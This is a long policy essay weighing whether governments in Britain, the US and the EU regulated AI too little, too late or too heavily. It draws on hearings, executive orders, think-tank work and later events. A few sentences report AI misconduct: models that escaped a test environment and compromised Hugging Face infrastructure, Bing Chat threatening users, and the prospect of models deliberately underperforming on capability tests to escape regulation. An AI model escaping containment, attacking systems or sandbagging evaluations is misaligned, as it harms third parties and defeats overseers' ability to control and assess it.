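In *How Washington Missed the Boat on AI Regulation*, published in Foreign Policy, Tufts University dean Bhaskar Chakravorti (2024) listed in detail what Congress had left undone. He was writing about the road map that a bipartisan Senate group published in May 2024. The group, led by Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer, had spent nearly a year on briefings, nine "Insight Forums" and consultations with more than 150 experts. It recommended spending $32 billion a year on non-defence AI innovation but left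 unnamed "relevant committees" to write the rules.

Chakravorti wrote that the road map said nothing about protecting the workers most at risk of displacement by generative AI, though 79% of working women were in vulnerable occupations, compared with 58% of working men. The road map left the courts to decide whether companies could train models on copyrighted work. It supported a federal privacy law but offered no specifics, at a time when only 18 states had comprehensive privacy laws. Chakravorti also wanted independent audits with enforceable penalties. New York City already required employers to audit hiring software for bias, but researchers at Cornell had found the law ineffective because it lacked standards. Chakravorti considered these gaps an economic failure as well as a social one, because people who distrust AI will be slower to use it.

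Kak and Myers West, who led AI Now, were harsher, calling the forums a "stalling tactic" that had diverted the momentum for regulation into a closed process dominated by industry.

The claim that talk of extinction crowded out other rules is more convincing for Britain than for the United States. The British government devoted its summit and its main new institution to frontier models. In Washington, neither group of critics got the legislation it wanted. Senator Marsha Blackburn complained at the May 2023 hearing that Congress had never set a national standard for online privacy, a failure that began well before lawmakers were discussing superhuman AI. Biden's executive order covered civil rights as well as weapons, and AI Now itself considered it a bright spot because it set rules for how the government used and bought AI.

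### Lobbying and officials' own caution

Companies had plenty of access to policymakers. Microsoft and Google had 169 lobbyists between them, many of whom met lawmakers or White House officials about AI legislation in the first half of 2023, according to the assessment in the Deccan Herald. OpenAI registered its first three lobbyists, and an industry group launched a $25 million campaign to promote AI's benefits. Altman met more than 100 members of Congress in the same six months, and more than 50 lawmakers attended a dinner with him in May. In September Schumer invited Altman, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other executives to a closed meeting about AI rules, and said that the companies knew the technology best. Industry groups told Europeans that regulation could put them behind the United States, and companies in Washington warned that China might pull ahead.

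Access did not always bring influence, though. Altman publicly asked for licensing and did not get it. The AI Now Institute doubts that his request was sincere, because fifteen months after his testimony he was lobbying against SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest companies for a narrow class of advanced models. Anthropic gave the bill hedged support, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A company can sincerely want a federal licence and still oppose a state bill. But OpenAI's opposition weakens the severe-risk critics' case, because once Congress drafted an actual law, OpenAI might have withdrawn the offer that they accuse Congress of wasting.

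In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach (2026) looked for industry influence in what senators said at six hearings that the same Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Technology companies supplied the largest group of witnesses. Leach found that senators took up three of the industry's ideas: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies were defending American values. The senators also tended to drop the industry's qualifications. For example, Altman said that OpenAI's systems could not yet help to cure cancer, but at the next hearing the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

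The order of events does not always fit this explanation. Leach quotes an executive of the chip company Nvidia saying at the third hearing that the AI genie was out of the bottle, but Senator Cory Booker, whom Leach also quotes, had used the same metaphor at the first. In May, Blumenthal likewise mentioned the promise of curing cancer before Altman began to speak. Senators may have picked up these ideas in private meetings with companies, or already held them.

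Other research has similar limits. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. Experts mentioned agenda-setting as a channel of influence in 15 interviews and advocacy in 13, but these are opinions and do not measure the effect on any law. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, identified 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles.

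That total depends heavily on which articles the researchers chose and how they read them. They found lobbying in 40% of the 25 articles from their own collection, but in only 3% of the 75 they sampled from Reuters. The two people coding each article agreed completely on 21 of the 100 before discussing their differences, and had no mechanism in common on 35. The researchers also count a government's adoption of "industry framing" as capture, so they could count an official who sincerely believed that early rules would do damage. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it.

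Officials had their own reasons to hesitate. France, Germany and Italy feared for their domestic start-ups. Dragos Tudorache, a lead negotiator for the European Parliament, wanted the AI Act to cover general-purpose models but worried about overregulating "things that are not yet clear". Representative Ted Lieu, who hosted the dinner with Altman, said of lawmakers, "We're not experts." Such caution makes lobbying more effective, because officials who doubt their own knowledge are more likely to rely on the companies. The available studies do not show how much of the inaction came from caution and how much from lobbying.

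### The comparison with social media

Blumenthal opened the May 2023 hearing by saying that Congress had faced the same choice over social media and had "failed to seize that moment". Marcus agreed that governments had acted too slowly and that many bad decisions "got locked in". Both groups of critics can point out that platforms grew for years with little regulation and were rich and hard to change by the time lawmakers took the harm to children and privacy seriously.

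The comparison is strong evidence about Congress. Durbin told the hearing that his committee had just unanimously approved four bills on the abuse of children online, after the issue had waited almost two decades. Yet in September 2026 the Associated Press reported that a bipartisan bill on children's internet safety had repeatedly stalled. Anyone who advised Congress in 2023 to wait until it understood AI better had to consider that it might never act.

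But the past mistake that Durbin stressed most was a law Congress passed in 1996, Section 230, which protects online platforms from liability for much of what their users post. Altman had agreed in an interview that it does not apply to generative AI. If that is right, then by not acting in 2023, Congress left AI companies exposed to ordinary lawsuits of the kind from which it had deliberately shielded the platforms.

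Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, tested the analogy between generative AI and social media by comparing their features. Both can personalise and moderate content, and both can be opaque to users. Appel therefore thinks that tools developed for social media, such as audits and access for outside researchers, could also suit chatbots. Unlike a social media platform, a chatbot is itself the user's conversation partner, serves many purposes, and usually filters its answers before anyone sees them. Appel considers most of these differences a matter of degree.

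The comparison with social media concerns content moderation, so it applies mainly to the use of AI products. It is much less useful for judging the development of frontier models, because social media has no close equivalent of a model that helps someone build a weapon. Critics worried about severe risks could say the analogy understates the danger, since Congress can still restrict a social network after seeing the damage but might not get the chance to act after a catastrophe. However, the history of social media cannot show that a licence would have prevented such a catastrophe. Senators also drew different lessons from that history. Blumenthal wanted transparency and liability for harm, while Blackburn wanted a national privacy law first.

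### Two different sets of laws

A licensing law for frontier models would have applied to a handful of companies, probably before they trained or released their largest systems. It would not have covered a small program that rejects job applicants because of their race. A civil rights or privacy law could have addressed that program, but might have done nothing about a dangerous model before its release.

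The disagreement has continued. Brundage complains that many of the state laws passed in 2025 were counterproductive or dealt with "less urgent risks", and that lobbying had weakened those aimed at frontier developers. Ramzanali and Lenhart (December 2026) argued nearly the opposite in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. They wrote that laws for a few frontier developers may be necessary, but will be "wholly incomplete" without rules for the data brokers, cloud services, search engines and app stores that AI companies depend on, which they said the United States never properly regulated. They proposed a new agency to enforce rules on safety testing, competition and data protection together.

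The two agendas conflict most directly over competition. Companies that already have lawyers and safety staff can more easily afford a licence. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, one of three civil society representatives at the table at Bletchley, praised the commitments to test models before release but warned against "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors". Opponents of concentrated power would also have had good reason to distrust an agreement among rival laboratories to slow down, even if the Defense Production Act shielded it from antitrust suits.

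Industry was divided along a similar line. At the May 2023 hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery urged Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, while Altman proposed licences for the most capable models. Each group of critics could therefore have found a large company whose stated position partly matched its own.

These critics also shared some common ground. Kak and Myers West wanted companies to demonstrate that their products were safe before releasing them, a requirement similar in form to a licence. Brundage includes an extreme concentration of power among the outcomes to avoid. A compulsory test before release could have covered both discrimination and help with weapons, though it would have left copyright and market power to other laws.

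### Whether Congress could have acted

The usual defence of the American record is that Congress had no majority for any particular bill. Lawmakers agreed that they should do something, but agreeing on a text was much harder, and different parties controlled the House and the Senate. Durbin warned in May 2023 that the Senate was designed to "slow things down". The president could not simply act in Congress's place either. Michael Depp of the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) said that July that going beyond voluntary frameworks "will require congressional action".

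Later events support this defence. By September 2026, one party controlled both chambers of Congress and company heads were again asking for oversight. Even so, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) expected nothing from Congress before the midterm elections except a weak measure on electricity costs. Senator Mark Warner told the Associated Press that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". Senator Rick Scott asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" after listing Congress's failures on election security and the budget.

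Still, majorities depend partly on what leaders choose to do. Schumer spent the months of greatest public attention on forums, and no bill imposing safety duties on frontier developers reached a vote in either chamber in 2023. A narrow bill might have had a better chance than a licensing agency, although nobody can know. The lack of a majority also does not excuse the Federal Trade Commission and the White House for leaving unused the powers they had without Congress.

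Britain's Conservative government had a majority in the House of Commons in March 2023, when it decided against an AI law. It could have introduced a bill requiring developers to submit their most capable models for testing.

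## The case that governments took sound first steps

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given six days before the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak (2023), then Britain's prime minister, defended his decision not to legislate. He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand", and said Britain would first build the expertise inside government to test AI models. President Biden's advisers made a similar case in Washington. On this view, governments in 2023 were right to gather information, hire specialists, set up testing bodies and obtain pledges from companies before writing detailed law.

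### Starting with little expertise

Officials started from a low base. Ian Hogarth, who led the UK taskforce, recalled in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* that the department responsible for AI had one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. By May 2024 his team had more than 30 technical researchers. He described this as building "state capacity", a government's practical ability to carry out its decisions. In May 2023 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said that nobody in government could get AI right. The taskforce's first report, published by the UK government that year, responded that this "cannot be true" if society was to cope with the technology.

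Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, gave one reason for the shortage in *International AI Policy* (2024), an interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank. The US military had paid for much of the early work on nuclear technology, radar and microprocessors, so officials understood these technologies and could influence them, but private companies paid for frontier AI. Governments also lacked regular contact with the developers. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who helped to design the UK taskforce, told TIME that governments had protocols for communicating with one another but none for OpenAI and Anthropic until 2023.

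Clifford also argued that most governments needed more expertise even if they only wanted to regulate. Supporters of licensing have good reason to agree, since a licensing office that cannot interpret a safety test has to take the developer's word for the result.

Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute rejected Sunak's premise, pointing to years of research on how AI works and on its greatest social and ethical risks (Oxford Sparks, *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech*, 2023). His objection is convincing for harms such as discrimination, which researchers had studied well before ChatGPT. It is weaker for the dangers of frontier models, because even their developers could not reliably predict what the next model could do.

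### Early action in Washington

Buchanan gave his fullest defence of the American record in *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a late 2025 interview on the technology policy podcast ChinaTalk. A small group of officials had joined the White House in 2021 convinced that computing power would drive progress in AI, though they could not yet prove it. They spent two years getting the chip controls adopted. Buchanan was proud that the administration had taken some of its biggest steps "before the whole world woke up", and the controls did precede ChatGPT, although he would have liked stricter chip rules sooner.

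However, the chip controls do not fit Sunak's reasoning, because they were binding and officials adopted them before the evidence about AI was conclusive. Buchanan argued that they made sense even without assuming very powerful AI, because the same chips were useful for nuclear weapons work and codebreaking. A government does not need to wait for better forecasts if a measure is worthwhile under all the plausible ones.

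At home, Buchanan preferred a "light touch". He argued that safety standards help a technology advance, citing American railways, where trains became faster as well as safer once companies and the government agreed on standards. But the railways are a poor argument for relying on voluntary standards, because Congress made air brakes and automatic couplers compulsory in 1893.

Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, told NPR's Shivaram in *Biden's legacy on AI policy* that government "can move much more quickly and did". Shivaram reported that Biden's main actions on AI came within about six months, much faster than earlier responses to large technology companies. Given the record on social media, that is a low standard, and only the executive branch met it.

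All these officials were judging their own or their colleagues' work. Buchanan also disclosed that he now advises Anthropic and other AI companies. Their accounts are good evidence of what they intended and the obstacles they met, but weaker evidence of what they achieved. Some outsiders were also favourable. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* called the Bletchley summit a very good idea and "overall, very well executed", but mocked Sunak's decision to interview Elon Musk in public.

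### Why it can pay to learn first

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the argument. Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that the next generation of AI models will be dangerous. A detailed law passed now would do 100 units of good if the models are dangerous. If they are safe, it would do 60 units of harm, because companies would waste money on compliance and drop useful products. The expected value of legislating now is therefore (0.5 × 100) − (0.5 × 60) = 20.

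Alternatively, the government could spend 5 on a year of testing, which we assume would settle whether the models are dangerous. The government would then pass the law only if they were, and the law would be worth 80 instead of 100 because it came a year late. The expected value of testing first is (0.5 × 80) − 5 = 35. Testing first is better because the government avoids passing a costly law that it did not need. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

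This result depends on the law being hard to reverse. If the government could repeal a mistaken law after a year, with a total loss of 10 instead of 60, it would do better to legislate and test at the same time. The expected value would be (0.5 × 100) − (0.5 × 10) − 5 = 40.

The EU's experience partly supports this argument. If its 2021 draft AI Act had already been law when ChatGPT appeared, adapting it to general-purpose models would have been slower. Testing bodies and taskforces commit a government to much less than a law does. Britain's AI Security Institute says its tests give governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene".

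### When waiting is a mistake

The argument fails if waiting closes off options. A developer could publish the weights of a dangerous model in the meantime, and no later law could recall every copy. If a law passed a year late is worth only 30 in the earlier example, testing first is worth (0.5 × 30) − 5 = 10, half as much as legislating immediately.

Delay can also make a law harder to pass. Clifford told ChinaTalk in early 2024 that Sunak had seen "a limited window of time to act". That was a reason to hold a summit and start a testing institute quickly, but also to legislate while the public was paying attention. The risk was greater in the United States than in Britain, where the government had a majority.

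The argument also fails if nobody uses what the government learns. In the example, the government would then lose the 5 it spent on testing. Buchanan applied a similar standard to the chip controls. He said a lead over China "buys us time", and that the United States would get "zero points" if it wasted that time.

He was less demanding about policy at home. In *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, an interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times, he said the administration had been "building a foundation" for its successors. Such answers frustrated Klein because they came from people who expected perhaps the most transformative technology in history within two or three years. Still, a government may study the evidence and reasonably decide that it needs no law, so the absence of one does not prove that officials wasted what they learned. The stronger criticism would be that the government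 found a serious danger and did nothing.

Another weakness is that companies controlled much of the information. Sunak said that developers should not be left "marking their own homework", yet his government depended on them to grant access voluntarily. Tests cannot settle whether a model is dangerous if its developer withholds the model or important facts about it. A short law making such access compulsory would have produced information without fixing detailed safety rules. The need to learn first is therefore a poor reason to leave testing voluntary, even though it is a good reason to postpone detailed rules. The American reporting duty fit this reasoning better because companies had to comply with it.

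### How far agencies carried out Executive Order 14110

In October 2024 the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) announced that federal agencies had finished on schedule every task due in the first year of the AI executive order. Researchers at Stanford University had been checking such claims against a list of 150 requirements, and reported their results in Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) and *Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order*. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined a smaller set of requirements in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

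| Check | Tasks examined | Confirmed complete | In progress | No conclusive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, tasks due within 90 days | 21 | 11 | 8 | 2 |
| Stanford HAI, tasks due within 180 days | 69 | 49 | 11 | 9 |
| GAO, selected tasks due by March 2024 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |

The White House had claimed that agencies completed every task covered by the two Stanford checks. The researchers counted a task as complete only if they found public evidence beyond the White House's own fact sheets. For example, they found no such evidence of a new working group on AI at the Department of Transportation. Agencies may have done some of this work without publishing it, and they had good reason to keep a few items secret, such as their assessments of risks to critical infrastructure.

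GAO could inspect internal documents and interview officials, which helps explain its better result. But it had chosen tasks for their clear deliverables, and all of them concerned management and hiring. Its finding described the position in June 2024 and did not mean that agencies had met every deadline. One agency issued its final framework for prioritising new technologies in government cloud services only on 27 June. The Stanford researchers last updated their tracker that month, so they did not test the White House's claim about the full year.

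Agencies complied much better than they had with earlier AI orders. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) found that 30 of 35 large agencies had published a plan for managing their own use of AI, or a statement that they used none. Only 5 of 40 agencies had published the plans required under a 2019 order.

But completing a task often meant only producing a document. Of the 42 agency plans that Wang and colleagues examined, 25 described work on internal guidance for generative AI, but only 9 explained how the agency was putting safeguards into practice. Each agency also had to appoint a chief AI officer, and 89% of the publicly named officers already had another senior job. About two-thirds of agencies made no specific request for AI funding in their 2025 budgets.

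In a one-year review by the Brookings think tank, the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler welcomed the new rules for the government's own AI but asked whether they would work. She had reason to doubt it, because an earlier order already required agencies to list their uses of AI, and in 2023 the Justice Department listed only four. None was facial recognition, although GAO had found that the department used it extensively.

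The order had less influence on private companies. Andrews, in *The White House AI executive order*, observed that much of the order was guidance for federal agencies. Kirk Nahra, a lawyer she interviewed, expected this guidance to shape later standards for business. According to the White House, developers did send the Commerce Department the information the order required. But a year after the order, the rule that would have required such reports every quarter was still only a proposal. The Stanford researchers and GAO checked whether agencies had completed their tasks and did not try to measure whether AI had become safer.

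The number of experts hired is also uncertain. Buchanan said the administration had hired "probably more than a thousand people" in 2023 and 2024 but gave no breakdown, while the White House reported just over 250 AI specialists by October 2024. The White House figure is better documented, but the two may cover different groups. For example, the government's hiring targets excluded the Defense Department, which expected to hire 2,500 AI professionals in a single year, according to FedManager's *“Unprecedented” Interest in Federal AI Jobs; AI Competency Model Released*.

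Many of these specialists worked on the government's own use of AI. TIME mentions projects to shorten waits for Social Security, simplify tax filing and help veterans track their medical care. This work was useful but did little to help officials judge frontier models.

The Trump administration soon lost much of this expertise. Most of the more than 200 experts recruited under Biden had gone by April 2025, according to *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* (Bennett, 2025). Many recent hires were easy to dismiss because they were still on probation, as Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* explains. The administration revoked the order but kept the chief AI officers and the lists of AI uses, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. Britain's institute survived a change of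 government in July 2024 and was still testing frontier models in 2026.

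## The case that governments acted too early or too heavily

President Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 because he thought it did too much. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which described earlier policies as "barriers to American AI innovation". It required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the goal of American dominance in AI. In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), the White House objected to "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" that it said would stifle private innovation and threaten the country's lead.

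Neither document estimated the cost of Biden's order or named a product it had delayed. Examples would have been hard to find, because the order's main requirement for developers was reporting, which applied only to models trained with more compute than any existing model had used. The more serious argument is about what such measures lead to.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made this case before most of the measures existed. In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, Thierer (2023) wrote that policymakers must choose a default, either the "precautionary principle", which presumes a new system is harmful until its maker proves it safe, or "permissionless innovation", which lets people build what they like until it does harm. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “White House Overreach on AI”*, given in March 2024, he described Biden's order as precautionary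 and urged Congress to regulate what AI systems do rather than how companies build them, mostly through existing agencies. He pointed out that 18 of the 25 largest digital companies were American, while Europe had chosen heavy regulation. But Europe also has less venture capital and a market divided by language, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the gap is due to regulation.

### Leicht's argument

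In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Anton Leicht (2024) accepted that there was strong evidence for future risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, bioterrorism and systems that escape their users' control, but he doubted that this justified laws before systems posing those risks existed. ChatGPT had drawn public attention that made new laws and institutions easier to obtain, and safety advocates used this policy window to push for binding rules. Two years later, California's SB 1047 had failed, Biden's order was in peril, and the EU AI Act was unpopular in the member states that mattered most for AI. Leicht was not convinced that a comprehensive safety law by 2028 had become much more likely.

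He blamed this partly on timing. Companies have to deal with a reporting duty or paperwork immediately, but a rule against a future danger is unlikely to noticeably improve anyone's life soon. Opponents therefore organise before the rule has any beneficiaries to defend it.

Advocates also lose credibility when their warnings do not soon come true. To justify strict rules, they had to describe the dangers vividly, and their careful qualifications got lost in short meetings and press coverage. Leicht gives the example of biological weapons. Some officials came away thinking the danger was more urgent than it was, and advocates who had stressed it lost credibility when later studies suggested that current models posed limited risk. He feared that officials would then disbelieve better-founded warnings.

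The campaigns also created awkward alliances. In Brussels, safety advocates mainly wanted rules for general-purpose models but ended up helping a broad civil society coalition save the whole AI Act. In California, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, which let critics portray the bill's supporters as people protecting their jobs from AI. When advocates and leading developers both favoured extensive testing, other critics called this regulatory capture. SB 1047's opponents had also got to know one another and could quickly regroup against the next bill.

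Leicht would have used the window to build institutions. He argued that the AI safety institutes had gained expertise quickly and met little resistance, since companies object more to particular powers than to having a testing body at all. When the next window opened, recommendations from an established government body would carry weight. He admitted that the American institute was vulnerable because the government had set it up as part of a contested policy.

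Leicht's argument assumes that AI becomes dangerous fairly smoothly, with visible warnings. He conceded that his view is "less persuasive" if dangers arrive in sudden jumps. He also thought that if 2023 was the only chance to pass strict laws, advocates should have pushed harder.

Much of Leicht's criticism is of advocates, and a good part of his evidence comes from a 2024 California bill. By his standard, Britain and the United States were right to set up their taskforce and institute in 2023. His argument is strongest against the EU's rules for general-purpose models. His account of lost credibility is also an insider's impression, with no measure of what officials believed before and after.

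### What early rules can cost

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published in May 2026, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan offer a way to judge how heavy a measure is. A measure is more "extraordinary", and needs a stronger justification, the more of these features it has:

- it restricts activity because of harms that people expect but have not yet seen;
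- it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as toolmakers instead of criminals;
- it bypasses ordinary lawmaking, for example through an executive order.

Biden's order had all three, but it mostly asked developers for information. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves consider chip export controls a "modest intervention" and place voluntary pre-release testing low on their scale. They object much more to licensing and to restrictions on models with public weights. They doubt either could work for long, because rivals can match the best models within months and AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium.

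Critics who say governments acted too early or too heavily use encryption as their main historical example. Besides imposing export rules that courts struck down in the 1990s, the US government proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. The restrictions did not last, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Limits intended to stop criminals could have kept a valuable defence from everyone else. In 2023, Italy's suspension of ChatGPT and China's clearance system for public chatbots did withhold useful tools.

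Compliance costs can also favour large companies. The Bloomberg Government opinion article *Overregulating AI Will Disrupt Markets and Discourage Competition* cites EU estimates that certain provisions of the AI Act may cost a developer €193,000 to €330,000 at the start and €71,400 a year after that. Google could easily absorb these costs, but a start-up might have to hire fewer engineers. This objection applies more to the Act's rules for high-risk uses than to its strictest duties for general-purpose models, which only the largest developers were likely to face.

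Delay has drawbacks too, even for people who dislike regulation. ECIPE (2024), a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, warned against "premature laws" but noted that slower action by the EU might have left its single market divided by different national rules. California faced no such immediate risk when it rejected SB 1047.

### Technical definitions that age

The AI Act is the best example of technology overtaking a law. Reuel and Undheim argue in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) that the Act might have done little about general-purpose models if it had become law before those models became widely used.

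The final Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American reporting threshold. Suppose developers needed only a third as much compute each year to reach the same ability. Matching a model that needed 10^26 operations in 2023 would then take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2025, well below the American threshold, and about 3.7 × 10^24 in 2026, below the European one as well.

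The Commerce Department could have replaced the American training compute threshold, and the European Commission can amend the one in the Act, but changing the number may not help if a new kind of system makes training compute the wrong thing to measure. In *A Moving Target* (July 2025), Leicht pointed to models that gain ability by doing more computation while they answer, which a training threshold does not count. He compared early AI rules to Britain's guns at Singapore, which were ready for an attack from the sea when the Japanese army came overland. He was unsure whether governments should regulate models, finished products or companies.

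Leicht considered laws that would take effect only once AI reached a set level of ability. He thought developers could too easily manipulate existing tests by making a model underperform to stay exempt, and that politicians would get little credit for a law that did nothing at first. But he also worried that by the time a new kind of AI had visible effects, it might be too late to act.

In autumn 2025 the European Commission announced that it would revise the AI Act before all of it was in force. The decision looks like an admission that the Act was rushed, though observers attributed it partly to heavy pressure from the Trump administration, according to The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026).

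### How much evidence to require

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the Trump administration, argued for waiting in Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*. Writing against SB 1047 in 2024, he said that anyone who thought it too dangerous to wait had to believe three things at once:

- AI models will leap from almost harmless to catastrophic;
- those models will be uncontrolled, for example because a developer publishes the weights or supervises users badly;
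- governments will remain indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

Ball found the first belief the most plausible and rejected the third. He noted that the federal government had taken extraordinary control of the economy within weeks during the pandemic. He thought Washington would probably act if evidence of danger appeared, and lawmakers could then write a law that fitted the actual risk. He added in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* that an agency created to prevent catastrophes would gradually come under pressure to regulate ordinary uses of AI.

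The list demands too much certainty before a government acts. A government only has to think the three claims likely enough, in combination, to justify the burden of a rule. If each claim independently had a 30% chance of being true, the chance of all three would be 2.7%. When the possible harm is a catastrophe, that chance could justify a light reporting duty, though perhaps not a burdensome licence.

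Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object that demanding proof of harm before regulating can prevent anyone from collecting that proof. Companies hold much of the evidence and have reasons to keep it private. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in early 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers advise firms against writing down dangers because plaintiffs could use the documents against them. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies also used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

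Casper and colleagues separate "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from "process" rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that scientific uncertainty can justify postponing substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They propose 15 measures that would produce evidence, including registration of large models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025, after Trump had revoked Biden's order, they found that the United States and Britain each had only one of the 15 in place, a government AI institute. The EU had enacted nine in full and five in part.

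They call the cost of a mistaken registration requirement "practically negligible" compared with the risks, but do not estimate it. In response to the fear that reporting will lead to stricter rules, they say officials would adopt those rules only if the new information persuaded them. That is too optimistic if, as Ball argues, regulators respond to interest groups as well as evidence.

However, the two sides are fairly close on process rules. Ball came to support SB 53, the transparency law that followed SB 1047, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him. Leicht endorsed reporting requirements and whistleblower protection, and Kapoor and Narayanan describe transparency and audits as common ground. These critics therefore have little objection in principle to the type of rule that Biden's order imposed on developers. They disagree with the other side mainly about bans and licences, which neither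 the US nor the UK government adopted for frontier models in 2023.

### Which warnings came true

In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, governments warned that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", including through cyberattacks. In OpenAI's tests that year, GPT-4 had been no better than existing hacking tools. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, and companies with early access warned that it could undermine the security of critical American infrastructure (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, *The Next Mythos Moments*, 2026). Even David Sacks, who had dismissed most such fears, called Mythos's cyber risks "more on the real side".

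The cyber warning was therefore right about what AI would be able to do roughly two and a half years later. The catastrophe had not happened by that summer, partly because Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and others had used a private version of Mythos to find and fix flaws first. Kapoor and Narayanan note that defenders had earlier adapted to automated tools that find bugs far faster than people can, but expect a rough transition for hospitals, schools and power grids, which have weaker defences.

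Warnings about losing control of AI have come partly true. In an April 2024 email, which Marginal Revolution published as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill*, Ball mocked SB 1047's references to models that break the law on their own and weights that escape from data centres as "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law". In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and, on their own, compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The bill's scenarios were more extreme, involving tens of millions of dollars in damage or the escape of a model's weights, and nothing so far has tested the warnings of human extinction.

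The warning that AI could help people make biological weapons remains unproven. In July 2026, Leicht and Phillips-Robins still treated this as a future danger, though they thought AI would probably come to help people design such weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan stress that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. They recommend better screening of synthetic DNA purchases, which Biden's 2023 executive order had promoted. Waiting for proof is riskier with biological weapons than it was with cyberattacks, because vaccines and protective equipment take far longer to prepare than a software fix.

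Mass unemployment, which Senator Blumenthal called perhaps his biggest nightmare in May 2023, had not happened by spring 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan cite average economic growth, unemployment below 5% and rising employment even in some jobs that seemed vulnerable. National averages can hide losses among particular groups, such as young workers.

Later events also tested the case for waiting. As Ball had predicted, the government was not indifferent. Two months after the Mythos announcement, Trump signed an order for classified tests of models' cyber abilities and voluntary early access for the government. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stressed that the order authorised no compulsory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to switch off its newest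 models for everyone. Even if earlier warnings had damaged advocates' credibility, officials still acted once companies that had used Mythos raised the alarm.

Congress had passed no law, though waiting was supposed to produce a better one. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quoted Ball himself calling the White House's handling of Mythos "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime", and blamed the lack of earlier regulation. In *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, written for the market-oriented American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2026) objected that companies now had to meet standards "devised in secret".

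Leicht's own emphasis had changed by then. He and Phillips-Robins wrote that neither the government nor outside testers were ready to examine models at scale before release. They argued that an executive who found that a model had a dangerous biological ability might hesitate to tell an administration that could respond with a ban, and no rule would require the executive to disclose it. They wanted officials to expand the government's testing body immediately, without waiting for Congress, and warned against "moving too slowly" on the most serious risks. They still thought haste was often the greater danger in other areas of AI policy, including the response to AI's economic effects.

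## What officials could have known at the time

Arguments based on how fast AI has improved since 2023 are vulnerable to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once we know that it happened. This applies both to some critics, who say officials should have seen the progress coming, and to some defenders, who say nobody could have. After ChatGPT's success, it is easy to remember the researchers who expected something like it and forget equally confident people whose favourite technology failed. The best protection is to look at what people wrote before they knew the outcome, and to count the wrong predictions along with the right ones.

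The argument also mixes up three questions:

- Did anyone foresee the pace of progress?
- Could officials have told in advance whom to believe?
- Did a prudent government need a confident forecast before it acted?

If enough people make predictions, somebody will be right by luck, so one accurate forecast does not show that officials should have trusted it. But officials could have had reason to prepare for an outcome they did not expect, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire.

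### What the scaling laws predicted

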